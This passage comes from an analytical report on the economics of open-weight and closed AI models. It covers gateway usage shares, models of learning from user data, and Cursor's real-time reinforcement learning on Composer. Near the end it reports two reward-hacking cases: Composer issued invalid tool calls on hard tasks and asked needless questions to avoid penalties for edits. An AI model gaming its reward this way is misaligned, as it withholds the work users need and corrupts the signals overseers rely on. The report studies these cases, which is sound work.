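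DeepSeek contributed most to the rise in open-weight models' share of tokens. It went from less than 1% of Vercel's tokens in April to a quarter in July, while Google fell from nearly 40% to 11%. DeepSeek's share of spending barely moved in July. More than 90% of that month's growth in the open-weight share of spending came from Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Until then, buyers had used open-weight models mostly because they were very cheap. Some now began to pay a substantial price for these two models to do work they used to give to closed ones.

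The 2026 figures also help explain why people kept paying more for closed models, a question Nagle and Yue left open. Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code, and among teams with more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four moved at least a tenth of their traffic to different models. Even so, Anthropic took 65% of July's spending while charging an average of 4.4 times as much per token as all other companies. Habit can hardly explain that when customers switch so readily. They probably get better results from Claude on some of their work.

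Switching models takes more than changing one line of code, though. Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, thinks harnesses and coding tools still need changes before they work equally well with any model, and he expects the open-weight share to keep rising as that happens (Vaughan-Nichols, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, 2026).

### How a model can lead in tokens and trail in revenue

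Suppose customers send 100 million tokens through a gateway and split them as Vercel's customers did in August, with 56 million going to open-weight models and 44 million to closed ones. At Nagle and Yue's average prices from 2025, the bills are:

- open-weight: 56 × $0.23 = $12.88
- closed: 44 × $1.86 = $81.84

The open-weight models have handled more than half the tokens and earned 13.6% of the $94.72. Vercel's own figure for August was 14%. The two shares are close because the price ratios were similar. Tokens from closed models cost 8.1 times as much as tokens from open-weight models in Nagle and Yue's data, and 7.8 times as much in Vaughan-Nichols's calculation from the August figures.

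In general, if open-weight models have a share *s* of the tokens and a closed token costs *r* times as much, the open-weight share of revenue is

*s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

With the price ratio *r* at 7.8, open-weight models would need about 89% of all tokens to earn half the money. At the 70% that heise online reported in October, they would earn about 23%. But the ratio varies. The same formula gives about 6 for July and nearly 10 or more for June, so the models' share of the money could be between 19% and 28%.

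The contrast is sharper for individual models. DeepSeek V4 Flash handled nearly a fifth of all tokens on Vercel's gateway in July, more than any other model. Because it cost a sixteenth of the average price, it accounted for little more than 1% of spending.

The price advantage belongs mainly to the cheapest open-weight models. In July, the typical leading open-weight model cost only about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to Tunguz (2026), while V4 Flash cost roughly 90% less.

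### Who the figures leave out

Most people who sign up with a gateway want to switch easily between models, so they are more likely than other buyers to try an open-weight one. Nagle told Eastwood this about OpenRouter's users. It strengthens the 2025 study's result, because even these buyers mostly chose closed models. But it also means that open-weight models' 56% share of tokens in the 2026 figures is probably higher than their share among other buyers.

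Vercel says its first index drew on more than 200,000 teams. These teams change models often. According to *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026), the half-life of a model on the gateway is six weeks, and four-fifths of July's tokens went to models that the gateway had not offered six months earlier. The totals could therefore change substantially if a few large apps switched models.

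Large companies have moved later. Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing company data, publishes figures from thousands of enterprises that use its gateway. Open-weight models' share of tokens there rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026). On Vercel's gateway, their share was already 36% in July. The Databricks figures cover only models that Databricks hosts, so they leave out Claude or GPT traffic that companies send through the gateway to outside providers. The true open-weight share among these customers may therefore be lower. Still, a fourfold rise in four months is good evidence that the move to open-weight models has spread beyond web developers.

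Data from all three gateways omit most use of closed models. They exclude chat subscriptions and the assistants inside other products, such as Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, and firms with direct contracts don't need a gateway. In late 2025, OpenRouter handled a little over 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's own API had averaged about 8.6 trillion a day that October, according to a16z's *State of AI*.

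Gateway figures for tokens and spending also leave out a great deal of open-weight use, because many companies run models on their own machines or rent them from specialist hosts. Lambert reports in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026) that Fireworks, one of the largest of these hosts, said in November that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models its customers had adapted. Vercel's whole gateway handles tens of trillions a month. The big cloud companies also host open-weight models, but Lambert could not find a published breakdown of their use, and he calls all the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

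Nobody can say which kind of model handles more of the world's tokens, because so much usage of both open-weight and closed models is missing from the data. Tunguz thinks open-weight models still have only a fraction of the total. The evidence that closed models lead in spending is much stronger. They lead even among the buyers most willing to leave them, and the subscriptions and direct contracts missing from the data bring in money for the closed labs.

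People often cite another number to show how far closed labs dominate. According to the summary of the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), "Three providers control 88% of enterprise AI API usage", but the article itself limits the claim to roughly 88% of production API use among US enterprises. Its author works for Reflection, a company that builds open-weight models, and credits the estimate to a 2025 report by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, one of the three providers, and in OpenRouter.

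The 88% describes American companies in 2025, before most of the change on the gateways, and it leaves out chat subscriptions and models that companies run themselves. It also doesn't measure the share held by closed models, because the other two providers, OpenAI and Google, also publish open-weight models, and some of the remaining 12% could be closed models from smaller companies. The figure is plausible as a description of who sold API access to American businesses in 2025, and it fits what Nagle and Yue found on OpenRouter, but it is a poor guide to late 2026.

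### Repetitive work and varied work

Lambert expects open-weight models to take over repetitive automation, such as labelling support requests or copying figures out of invoices, while closed models help people directly with work that changes from hour to hour.

There are good economic reasons to expect this. A firm that runs one task a million times can test a cheap model on a few hundred old cases, fine-tune it if it falls short, and then save a little money on every run. Someone who needs help with many different jobs, such as contracts and spreadsheets, cannot test a model on each one beforehand. Mistakes waste that person's time, so a more reliable model is worth a higher price.

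Some evidence suggests that companies use open-weight models for repeated or less demanding tasks. Fireworks processes 40 trillion tokens a day on models that customers have adapted, and few would go to that trouble for a task they did only once. Among the buyers Gillin interviewed, Dhruv Amin, whose company sells an app-building tool, says most agent work is not hard enough to need a frontier model. Another, the customer-support firm DevRev, found almost the same accuracy with open-weight and closed frontier models on its own test of company tasks. Tunguz calculates that 84% of tokens on OpenRouter go to models below the state of the art. The six most popular of these perform about 77% as well as the best models and cost 2.5% as much as Claude Fable 5.

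Vercel's breakdown by kind of work fits less well. Back-office agents do much of what people usually mean by automation, but they are the most expensive work on the gateway per token. Their share of spending is about two and a half times their share of tokens. Personal assistants, which help people directly with all kinds of tasks, cost little per token. DeepSeek more than tripled its share of personal-assistant tokens in July, mostly by taking share from Google.

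Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) offers a simpler explanation: buyers pay more when a wrong answer would cost them more. An agent that pays invoices may repeat the same task all day, but any mistaken payment is expensive. A personal assistant that suggests a poor restaurant does little harm. This explanation fits the back-office figures better than Lambert's distinction, though the two overlap because buyers can more easily check and correct a cheap model on a repetitive task.

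Open-weight and closed models are also used in the same field. In coding, the gateway's largest use, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of July's tokens, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending. Individual products combine them too, and most apps with over a million requests use eleven or more models. A developer might, for example, have a cheap model search the files and an expensive one plan the change.

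Closed labs also compete for the cheap work. According to Kitson's figures, OpenAI's two expensive models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 27% of the company's tokens on the gateway and 71% of its revenue there between 4 and 16 September. Its cheap models, Luna and Nano, had more than twice as many tokens but earned a ninth as much. A token from the expensive models therefore cost at least eighteen times as much as one from the cheap models, which is a wider gap than the average between closed and open-weight models. If repetitive work goes to whichever model is cheapest, some of it will stay with the closed labs.

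The other half of Lambert's prediction is harder to test because much of the direct help people get from AI comes through subscriptions to products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, and a gateway's figures include none of that use. People also react most often to what a model has done when they use it this way.

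## When learning from users becomes a lasting advantage

Much of the feedback from these subscriptions goes to closed labs, and many people conclude that the labs' lead must reinforce itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international panel of experts, calls this a network effect. Economists had already studied the same loop in maps, search engines and thermostats, and they find that it can protect a leader for a long time, but only if the data keep adding value that rivals can't get some other way.

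### How data-enabled learning differs from its relatives

The term *data-enabled learning* comes from the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020), they use it for the whole loop in which customers' data improves a product and the better product attracts more customers. Google Maps is a standard example. Each driver's phone shows how fast traffic is moving, so more drivers improve the predictions, which attracts more drivers.

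In the older idea of learning by doing, experience lowers costs. An aircraft maker that has built a hundred planes can build the next one more cheaply and charge less for it. In data-enabled learning, experience makes the product worth more to buyers, so a leader can charge more as it moves ahead.

Learning from users also differs from ordinary network effects. People use a classified-ads site because other people are on it, and a new site with better software is useless until the buyers and sellers move. Claude subscribers benefit from other users only if Anthropic learns something from those users and puts it into the model, and for that purpose a customer who left last year may be as useful as one who joined today.

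A lead in data is easier to attack than one built on ordinary network effects. In *Data-enabled learning* (2021), a policy article, Hagiu and Wright point out that a rival can buy data or write a better algorithm, while a rival to a classifieds site has to win over its users. They recall the software entrepreneur Scott Cook saying that products with ordinary network effects "get better while I sleep", whereas a firm that relies on data has to keep cleaning it and retraining on it.

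### Learning across users and learning about one user

Hagiu and Wright use *across-user* for learning pooled from many customers, as in traffic prediction. They use *within-user* for learning specific to one customer, as when a smart thermostat learns when a household likes the heating on.

Feedback on language models contains both kinds, in roughly equal parts by one estimate. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a model to sort complaints and corrections from public chat logs. The model classified 47.9% as feedback that should apply to anyone asking the same question. The rest mostly reflected a user's taste or circumstances, such as asking for a pasta recipe and then adding that it should be vegan. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the classifications. The sample consisted of chats in English, so the proportion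 could be quite different for agents working in companies.

Within-user learning creates a *switching cost*. Suppose an assistant has spent a year learning a law firm's house style, and the firm values this at $200 a month. To win the firm over, an otherwise equal rival has to be $200 a month cheaper until it has learned the same things. But the first assistant has no advantage with a law firm that has never used it. In *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) applies this to customised versions of ChatGPT for companies. These improve as employees use them, but what they learn stays out of the general model. He asks whether a company could take its activity logs to a competing provider, since the logs contain the original provider's data as well as the company's.

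In Hagiu and Wright's model, the winner earns more from across-user learning than from within-user learning, even though within-user learning locks customers in. Customers who look ahead know that within-user learning will tie them more closely to the seller with each purchase, so they insist on a lower price beforehand. With across-user learning, one customer's choice has no noticeable effect on the future, so customers don't ask for a lower price in return.

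Learning about each user and learning across users give the strongest advantage when combined. A user who expects to become attached to one product will want the one that others will choose, because their data will improve it. This produces a true network effect even if the products are free. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) also found in Yahoo's search data that more information about each user made learning across users more efficient.

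Open-weight models can benefit from switching costs too, even if their developers never see the usage data. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), Xu, Wang and colleagues model a company that adapts another developer's model for its own customers. As the company runs the model, its staff learn where it fails and how to adjust it, which makes the next model from the same family cheaper to adapt. A firm that has spent two years adapting Qwen models therefore has a reason to choose the next Qwen model, whoever hosts it. That reason is weaker if the staff can apply what they have learned to other models.

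### Hagiu and Wright's model, step by step

The model has two firms, an incumbent I and an entrant E, which compete period after period. Firm i's product is worth

s_i + f_i(min{N_i, T_i})

to a customer. The first term, s_i, is the *standalone value*, meaning what the product would be worth without any customer data. For a language model, that includes what comes from pretraining, bought data and good engineering. N_i is the number of periods in which the firm has served the market, and so measures the data it has collected. The *learning function* f_i turns that experience into extra value. It never falls as data accumulate, but beyond the threshold T_i more data add nothing.

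Both firms have the same cost per customer, and all customers have the same preferences. Each customer buys the product whose value most exceeds its price. The firms can undercut each other until one can go no lower, and the other gets every customer for that period, along with their data.

Once both firms have passed their thresholds, they have nothing more to learn, and neither will sell below cost. The entrant then wins if

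s_E + f_E ≥ s_I + f_I,

where each f is the full value of that firm's learning. An entrant that can learn as much as the incumbent needs only to match its standalone value. (Hagiu and Wright give ties to the entrant.) If it can learn less, it has to make up the difference with a better product.

Before the thresholds, a firm may sell at a loss, because this period's customers supply data that will earn money later. Suppose the incumbent's data add 10 to the value of its product. The entrant has no data, but each period of serving the market would add 2 until it also reached 10. If it won from the start, its learning would fall short of the incumbent's by 10, then 8, 6, 4 and 2. Let δ be what a dollar next period is worth today. The standalone lead that the entrant needs is a weighted average of those shortfalls:

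(1 − δ)(10 + 8δ + 6δ² + 4δ³ + 2δ⁴).

With δ at 0.9, this is about 2.6, or about a quarter of the incumbent's advantage from data. With δ at 0.5, when future profits count for much less, it is about 8.1. A data lead therefore gives the incumbent little protection against a rival with a slightly better product and patient investors.

The firm that creates the most total value over time wins, which is efficient, but customers may get little of the benefit. The winner only has to beat the loser's best offer, so it can raise its price as its product improves. It can also charge more because the loser makes less generous offers as its chances of winning fall.

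Hagiu and Wright also find that making learning easier for both firms can help either the leader or the follower. If neither firm has enough data yet to learn anything useful, needing less data helps the leader, who reaches the required amount first. If both are already improving, it helps the follower, because the leader reaches the limit of its improvement sooner. Language-model developers are probably in the second situation, so a training method that needed less feedback would tend to narrow the gap.

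### What the condition means for a cheaper open model

Serving costs differ between real models. With a cost c for each firm, the same reasoning gives

s_E + f_E − c_E ≥ s_I + f_I − c_I.

Suppose a closed model does a job worth $1.00 to the customer and costs 30 cents to run, while an open-weight model does a slightly worse job, worth 90 cents, and costs 10 cents to run. The closed lab can leave the customer with at most 70 cents of value, while a company hosting the open-weight model can leave 80 cents. The open-weight model wins even though it is worse and may have learned less from users.

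Prices are a poor guide to how often this will happen. Closed models cost about eight times as much per token as open ones on Vercel's gateway in August, but part of that gap is profit that a lab could give up if it had to. Only the difference in costs would remain if labs competed harder on price. Customers also differ, so the market doesn't go to a single winner as it does in the theoretical model.

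An open-weight developer is worse off than Hagiu and Wright's entrant in two ways. The entrant learns from every customer it wins, but a developer whose weights run on other companies' servers could win the whole market and still see only a small part of the data. The entrant can also sell at a loss now because it expects profits later, but an open-weight developer may never earn those profits if any host can serve its model at cost. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on standalone value and low cost, or on a backer who funds the model for other reasons.

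In *Is knowledge power?* (2021), Hagiu and Wright note that a learning advantage doesn't last if rivals can see the improvement and copy it. Rivals can easily copy changes to a program's visible design, but they can't see how a call centre assigns difficult calls. A language model's answers are visible to anyone who pays for them, so distillation can turn some of what a closed lab learned from its users into standalone value for its rivals.

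### How forced data sharing can weaken competition

Hagiu and Wright show that making the leader share its data, an obvious remedy for a data advantage, can leave customers worse off. This is because a firm that expects to get data for free has less reason to offer low prices to attract users and collect its own.

In the example above, suppose the entrant has a standalone lead of 5 and δ is 0.9. Without a sharing rule, the entrant wins immediately by selling at a loss, and customers get at least what the incumbent could offer at cost, because the entrant has to match that to win. Now suppose a law will give the incumbent's data to the entrant after one period. The entrant no longer has a reason to sell at a loss, and its first-period offer is worth 5 less than the incumbent's offer at cost. The incumbent keeps the customers for that period and raises its price until they are 5 worse off.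 Afterwards the entrant takes over, and customers do exactly as well as they would have without the law.

Sharing still increases total value in this case, because the entrant's product reaches full quality sooner. It hurts customers only if the entrant's lead is in a middle range, here from about 2.55 to 10. With a smaller lead, the entrant would have offered little or no discount without the law, and customers gain from stronger competition once it has the data. With a larger lead, the entrant wins immediately with or without the law.

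Xu and colleagues find a similar effect when a rule forces a developer to be fully open. A developer may charge a low fee at first so that a customer learns to work with its model and stays. If full openness makes it too easy to move to a rival, the developer has nothing to gain from the low fee and raises it. The customer may then adapt the model less and use it less, and society can lose more in the first period than it gains in the second. This loss can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to the rival's model, because the customer is then harder to keep even without the rule.

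Both results depend on discounts that firms would otherwise have offered, so they are a weaker objection to pooling data among open-weight developers, who are unlikely to recoup the cost of such discounts later.

### What it costs to split the data

Premise 3 of the argument from users is that open-weight use scatters the data. The cost of this can be put in years. Suppose the amount of usage data grows *g*-fold a year and a single company collects all of it. After *t* years it has *D* × *g*^*t*, where *D* is the amount at the start. If *n* developers share the same data equally, each has

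*D* × *g*^*t* / *n* = *D* × *g*^(*t* − ln *n* / ln *g*).

Each developer therefore has as much data as the single collector had ln *n* / ln *g* years earlier, where *n* is the number of developers and *g* is the factor by which data grow each year. With ten developers, the lag is one year if data grow tenfold annually, about 2.1 years if they grow threefold, and about 5.7 years if they grow by 50%.

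Developers with equal methods and equal data get equally good models, so whatever the shape of the learning curve, each of the ten has a model today as good as the single collector's was a year or two ago. The shape determines how much this lag matters. If quality rises with the logarithm of data, the gap in quality stays constant for as long as growth continues. If data stop helping at some threshold, the single collector reaches it first and the others catch up ln *n* / ln *g* years later.

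The shares needn't be equal, since only the ratio between two developers matters. A closed lab with 30% of the world's usage data has ten times as much as an open-weight developer with 3%, the same ratio as between a single collector with all the data and one of ten developers sharing it equally. No closed lab sees what its rivals' customers do, so even the leading one has well short of all the data.

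Old data may lose their value, as they do in news recommendation. *The Editor and the Algorithm*, a study of automatic recommendations on a news site, found that performance deteriorated quickly when the site stopped updating its data on each reader. If only the past month's data are useful, the lag in the formula stays the same, because the small developer's monthly data are also *n* times smaller. But a newcomer no longer has to match years of stored records, and can catch up as soon as it has as many users as its larger rival.

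These lags are longer than most capability lags. A developer with a tenth of the leader's data would trail by a year even if usage data grew tenfold annually, whereas estimates for 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind. For a tenfold difference in data alone to produce Raschka's 93-day lag, usage data would have to grow more than 8,000-fold a year. Usage data therefore can't be the main influence on how fast models improve on these tests, unless the leading open-weight developers have far more than a tenth of the closed labs' data. It could still matter a good deal for qualities that the tests don't measure.

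### Returns to data in web search

Economists have measured the learning curve most closely in web search, where each click provides a little feedback. Google argues that the returns from more data diminish quickly. Its critics reply that many searches are so rare that a small search engine never gets enough of them to learn from.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used internal logs from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They took 43,991 search terms with no record in the previous year and followed them for the next year. They measured quality by the share of searches in which the user clicked the top result.

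A simple comparison of early and late searches would mislead, because the people searching change. When a news story breaks, the first searchers want to read about it, while later ones may only want to check a date and never click. The researchers therefore counted only those changes in clicks that they could predict from a change in the top result. They then fitted the curve

*r* = α + β(*n*^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

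where *r* is the click-through rate and *n* is the number of earlier searches for the term. If θ is 0 the curve is a straight line, and as θ approaches 1 it becomes a logarithm. The estimate was 0.95, so the returns are very nearly logarithmic. By their figures, each doubling of the searches for a term adds roughly half a percentage point, whether from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

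The main assumption is that more data affects clicks only through the results Bing shows and their order. The sample also contains only new search terms, so the researchers had to extend the curve to terms with far more searches to estimate the effect of Google's data. The basic estimate leaves out what Bing learns about one term from similar ones, but including this hardly changed the result. The researchers call the whole exercise more speculative than the field experiment in the same paper, in which they paid people to change search engines. When they combined the two, they estimated that sharing Google's data with Bing would leave Google's market share the same after rounding, because Bing's results would improve only slightly and users barely responded to the quality of results.

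They calculate that a search term's click-through rate rises by 6.1 percentage points between its first search and its 5,000th. Schäfer and Sapi's work on Yahoo found a rise of 3 to 5 points, so the 6.1-point estimate is not unusually low.

A German experiment suggests larger returns from user data for a small company. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for the same searches with twelve different amounts of its click data, from 0.1% to all of it. Nearly 600 people then rated a selection of the results without knowing where they came from. For popular searches, quality stopped improving at about 20% of the data, and Cliqz did about as well as Google. For rare searches, which made up 74% of the traffic, Cliqz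 did much worse than Google, and its results were still improving when it used all its data.

The experiment avoids the problem of changing users. Klein and colleagues think it understates the value of data, because Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm for each amount of data. The experiment can't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with more data. Shortly afterwards, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

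Klein and colleagues also cite a trial in China, in which a smaller search engine lost access to the market leader's data and clicks on its search suggestions fell by 4.6%. If that figure is relative, the effect is about the same size as the one at Bing, where the rise from 23.5% to 24.8% is a relative increase of 5.5%.

The results for Bing and Cliqz are compatible, because on a logarithmic curve the first hundred searches for a term help as much as going from 100 to 10,000. Cliqz saw its rarest searches about once a week, so it was near the start of the curve, while Bing was much further along. An open-weight developer with a popular app and coding subscription, such as Moonshot, is probably closer to Bing. A developer that publishes weights but has hardly any users of its own is more like Cliqz, and would gain much more from other people's data.

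### Learning curves for language models

A few studies have directly measured the value of user data for language models. *Vela* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, used the records of 100,000 people on a social media platform. The team trained a version of Qwen with 35 billion weights to predict or explain what a person did next, such as which product they bought, from the earlier part of their history. The model scored 51.5 on the team's own test before this training, 59.2 after 4,700 examples and 63.0 after 75,000. Two-thirds of the gain came from the first sixteenth of the data, and each later doubling added about one point.

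That is close to the logarithmic curve in search, but some of the improvement is distillation rather than learning from users' behaviour, because a much larger Qwen model wrote the answers that the small one trained on. When the small model trained on 9,375 of its own answers instead, it gained only 2.0 points. Its average on general tests of mathematics, science and following instructions rose by 4.0 points when it trained on the larger model's answers, but not at all when it trained on its own.

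Researchers disagree about how useful ordinary conversations are for training models. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched two large collections of chats for implicit feedback, such as a user rephrasing a question after a bad answer. Using the content of that feedback improved a model's performance on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. They concluded that the feedback was a noisy training signal.

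Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the problem lies partly in how researchers test user feedback. They asked models to revise poor answers from real conversations, with and without the user's comment. With the comment, a large model fixed 89% of the problems instead of 70%, and a small model fixed 53% instead of 26%. They then had another AI model compare the two revisions in cases where only the one made with the comment fixed the problem. This judge picked the correct revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. A lab that relies on such judges could easily conclude that feedback doesn't help.

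The experiment shows that users' comments contain information the models lack. It doesn't show that training on those comments improves answers to other people, because the models were given the comment when they revised. The automatic check of whether a real problem had been fixed also agreed only weakly with human annotators. The large model gained less than the small one (19 points versus 27) because it could already fix more by itself, which is consistent with diminishing returns.

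More data can even make a model worse. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that a model's overall performance fell as the share of newly collected prompts in its training rose from 10% to 20% and then 50%. The researchers suggest that good prompts are scarce. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that more varied data improved the model that scores answers, but that the training as a whole gave diminishing returns to extra computation. Methods have changed a great deal since then, but both results are still a reason to doubt that a lab with ten times as many conversations has ten times as much to learn from.

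### Whether clicks are a fair guide to agents

If agents learn from their users as Bing learns from clicks, the second premise of the argument from users is weak. More data would keep helping, but a rival with far less could come close. We have good reason to expect some similarity. In both cases, a company guesses from people's behaviour whether they got what they wanted. It soon has all the data it can use on common requests, and most of what it still has to learn is in rare ones. *Vela* also found a similar curve in a language model.

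AI agents get richer feedback than search engines do. A click shows that somebody preferred one link, while a programmer who rejects an edit and writes a better one has supplied a worked example. Clicks also mainly improve a search engine's results for the term people searched for. Training a language model changes weights that it uses for every task, so a correction in one company's accounts might help with another's. This could make each piece of feedback more valuable, but it could also mean that a smaller developer needs less feedback to teach its model the same thing.

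Small improvements may also be worth more. If an agent gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, it finishes about 37% of such tasks. At 99.5% it finishes about 61%. Hagiu and Wright make a similar point about driver-assistance systems, where a moderate amount of driving is enough to reach 90% accuracy but the value is in getting from there to 99.99%. So a small gain in accuracy can greatly increase what customers will pay. In search, a poor top result wastes a few seconds of the user's time, which may be why people in the Bing study cared so little.

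Other differences between search and agents favour the smaller developer. Old search logs stay useful because the best result for a query is often still the best today, but last year's agent logs came from an older model, so they are no longer on-policy for training a new one. Agent developers can also get some feedback without users, since a program can check whether code runs, while only a person can say whether a search result was what they wanted. Users also take longer to reveal an agent's mistakes. For example, someone may accept a contract clause today and discover the problem in a year.

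A large stock of old data may also be the wrong kind. Hagiu and Wright quote Dennis Mortensen, the founder of x.ai, whose software arranged meetings by email. Google had the world's calendars and inboxes, but Mortensen said of conversations between a software agent and a person, "They actually have no data set, as in zero." A company could collect that data only by running an agent and seeing how people replied. Search giants therefore have no automatic advantage in agents. Companies whose agents people already use do have an advantage, as long as they can still learn from new replies.

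Researchers have found diminishing returns from user data in nearly every setting they have studied, but the search studies' gain of 1.3 percentage points in clicks is little help in estimating how much more reliable an agent could become. Better evidence has to come from companies that train agents on real use, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor does.

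## How a coding assistant is trained on its users' reactions

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent that can read a project, edit its files and run commands. Its maker first sold access to other companies' models and later trained its own model, Composer, partly on how programmers reacted to Composer's work. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November but kept its harness (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

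In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor learns from these reactions using reinforcement learning on live use, which they call real-time RL. Cursor first tried it on Tab, the small model that completes code as the programmer types.

### From an edit to a new version in five hours

Coding agents are trained mostly in simulation. The developer copies a software project onto an isolated computer, gives the model a task and scores the result, for example by running the project's tests. The simulated computer can be very close to a real one, but the person using it is much harder to simulate. Programmers give vague instructions, change their minds and reject code that passes every test. Some researchers have a second model play the user, but that model's errors then affect the training. Real-time RL avoids this problem by using sessions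 with real users.

Each round of training starts when Cursor deploys a version of Composer. Suppose a programmer asks it for a password-reset page. Composer edits three files, and the programmer keeps two of the edits, undoes the third and complains that the login no longer works. The editor records these reactions. Cursor collects them with the model's output, billions of tokens in each round, and turns the reactions into rewards, which are higher when the user seems satisfied. The training program then uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.

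Before releasing the new version, Cursor runs it on standard tests to check that nothing has become much worse. One of them, CursorBench, consists of tasks from Cursor's engineers' own work. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one and the next round begins. Each round takes about five hours.

Cursor keeps the exact rewards secret. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, declined to describe them in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, so outsiders don't know how much an undone edit counts compared with an angry message.

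### Why the method needs many users and control of the product

Short rounds keep the data on-policy, or nearly so, because users are reacting to the version that Cursor is about to adjust. A month-old record might show users rejecting a behavior that later rounds have already corrected, and training on it could push the model too far the other way. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to make this overshooting more likely.

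Even fresh reactions are a noisy measure of the model's work. In simulation, Cursor can have the model attempt the same task many times and compare the attempts. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0 and 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.75. Each success then counts as +0.25 and each failure as −0.75, so the training favours what the successful attempts did differently, however easy or hard the task was. A real user gets only one answer. If the user undoes the edit, the model may have done poor work, the task may have been too hard for any model, or the user may have had a better idea. Cursor can separate these causes only by averaging over a very large number of sessions.

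Suppose users keep 80% of a coding assistant's edits, and twenty new versions together raise this to 82%. An A/B test, which gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users, would need roughly 6,000 edits per group for an 80% chance of detecting the whole improvement. Detecting one version's average share of it, a tenth of a percentage point, would take roughly 2.5 million edits per group. Training on users' reactions is harder than running the A/B test, because it also has to identify which of the model's behaviors made the difference.

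A developer with a tenth of Cursor's users could need up to two days to gather the data Cursor gathers in one round. It could keep the data on-policy by using the same version of the model throughout, but it would improve the model far less often.

Cursor also benefits from owning the editor. It can see whether an edit is still in the code later, and it can replace the model without asking anyone when people use Auto, which lets Cursor choose the model. A company that only sells access through an API sees the request and its own answer, but may never learn what happened to the code. A bank that runs downloaded weights in its own building is unlikely to install a new version every five hours.

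Real-time RL is also inefficient. Cassano says the processors sit idle for long periods while Cursor waits for reactions, whereas in simulation training can continue while the model makes its next attempts. A bad experiment also annoys paying customers. Cursor has to make the model good by other means first, because people won't use a bad model enough to provide much feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the hosting company that helped Cursor train Composer 2, calls the live stage "the cherry on top".

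### How much Composer 1.5 improved

Jackson and colleagues report three results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5 among people using Auto:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency, the wait for a response | −10.3% |

They give no starting levels or margins of error, and they don't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If the changes are relative, users who had kept 80% of edits would now keep about 81.8%, and 10 complaints per 100 messages would fall to about 9.7. Few programmers would notice either change, though both are worth having for a company that handles a huge number of edits. The gain in kept edits is about as modest as the gain Bing's search results would get from Google's data.

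The largest change, in speed, is the weakest evidence for learning from users, because a program can time a model without them. Cursor's simulated training for Composer 2 already penalizes using too many tokens and tool calls. The fall in dissatisfied messages is better evidence because it reflects users' judgement.

Small gains would matter more if Cursor could repeat them month after month, but these three figures can't show whether it can. They therefore support the first premise of the argument from users, that use improves a model, but don't test the second, that more use keeps helping.

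### When the reward is wrong

Twice during training, Composer learned to earn a higher reward by behaving worse. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, where a model learns to exploit a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the job.

The first case involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid call. To see why that was a mistake, suppose a success scores +1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. If Composer has a probability *p* of succeeding, the average score for a proper attempt is

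*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

This is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so on hard tasks an invalid call scores better than a real attempt. As a result, Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask the user questions when an edit was risky, because a question contains no edit and so could not be penalized for bad code. Asking is often right when a request is unclear, but the reward never gave Composer an incentive to stop asking and write the code. Without a change to the reward, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

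Jackson and colleagues argue that live use makes such tricks easier to catch. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users want their work done and react badly when it isn't. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. Both failures show how hard it is to design such a reward. Some users no doubt disliked the needless questions, but their annoyance could correct the model only if it affected the reward. More users would not have helped, since the model would have learned the same bad habit more reliably from a larger sample. Cursor needed engineers who were watching for the problem and could change the reward. The reward also misses faults that users discover late, such as a security hole in an edit they kept.

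Longer tasks will change the feedback again. Composer now usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. An agent that works alone all day will get fewer reactions, though each will be a judgement on finished work. A five-hour round can't include a user's verdict on an eight-hour task, so Cassano expects to lengthen the rounds again, after shortening them to make training stable. Cursor would then have fewer reactions and fewer updates on long tasks, where small differences between models matter most.

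### Most of the measured gain came from simulation

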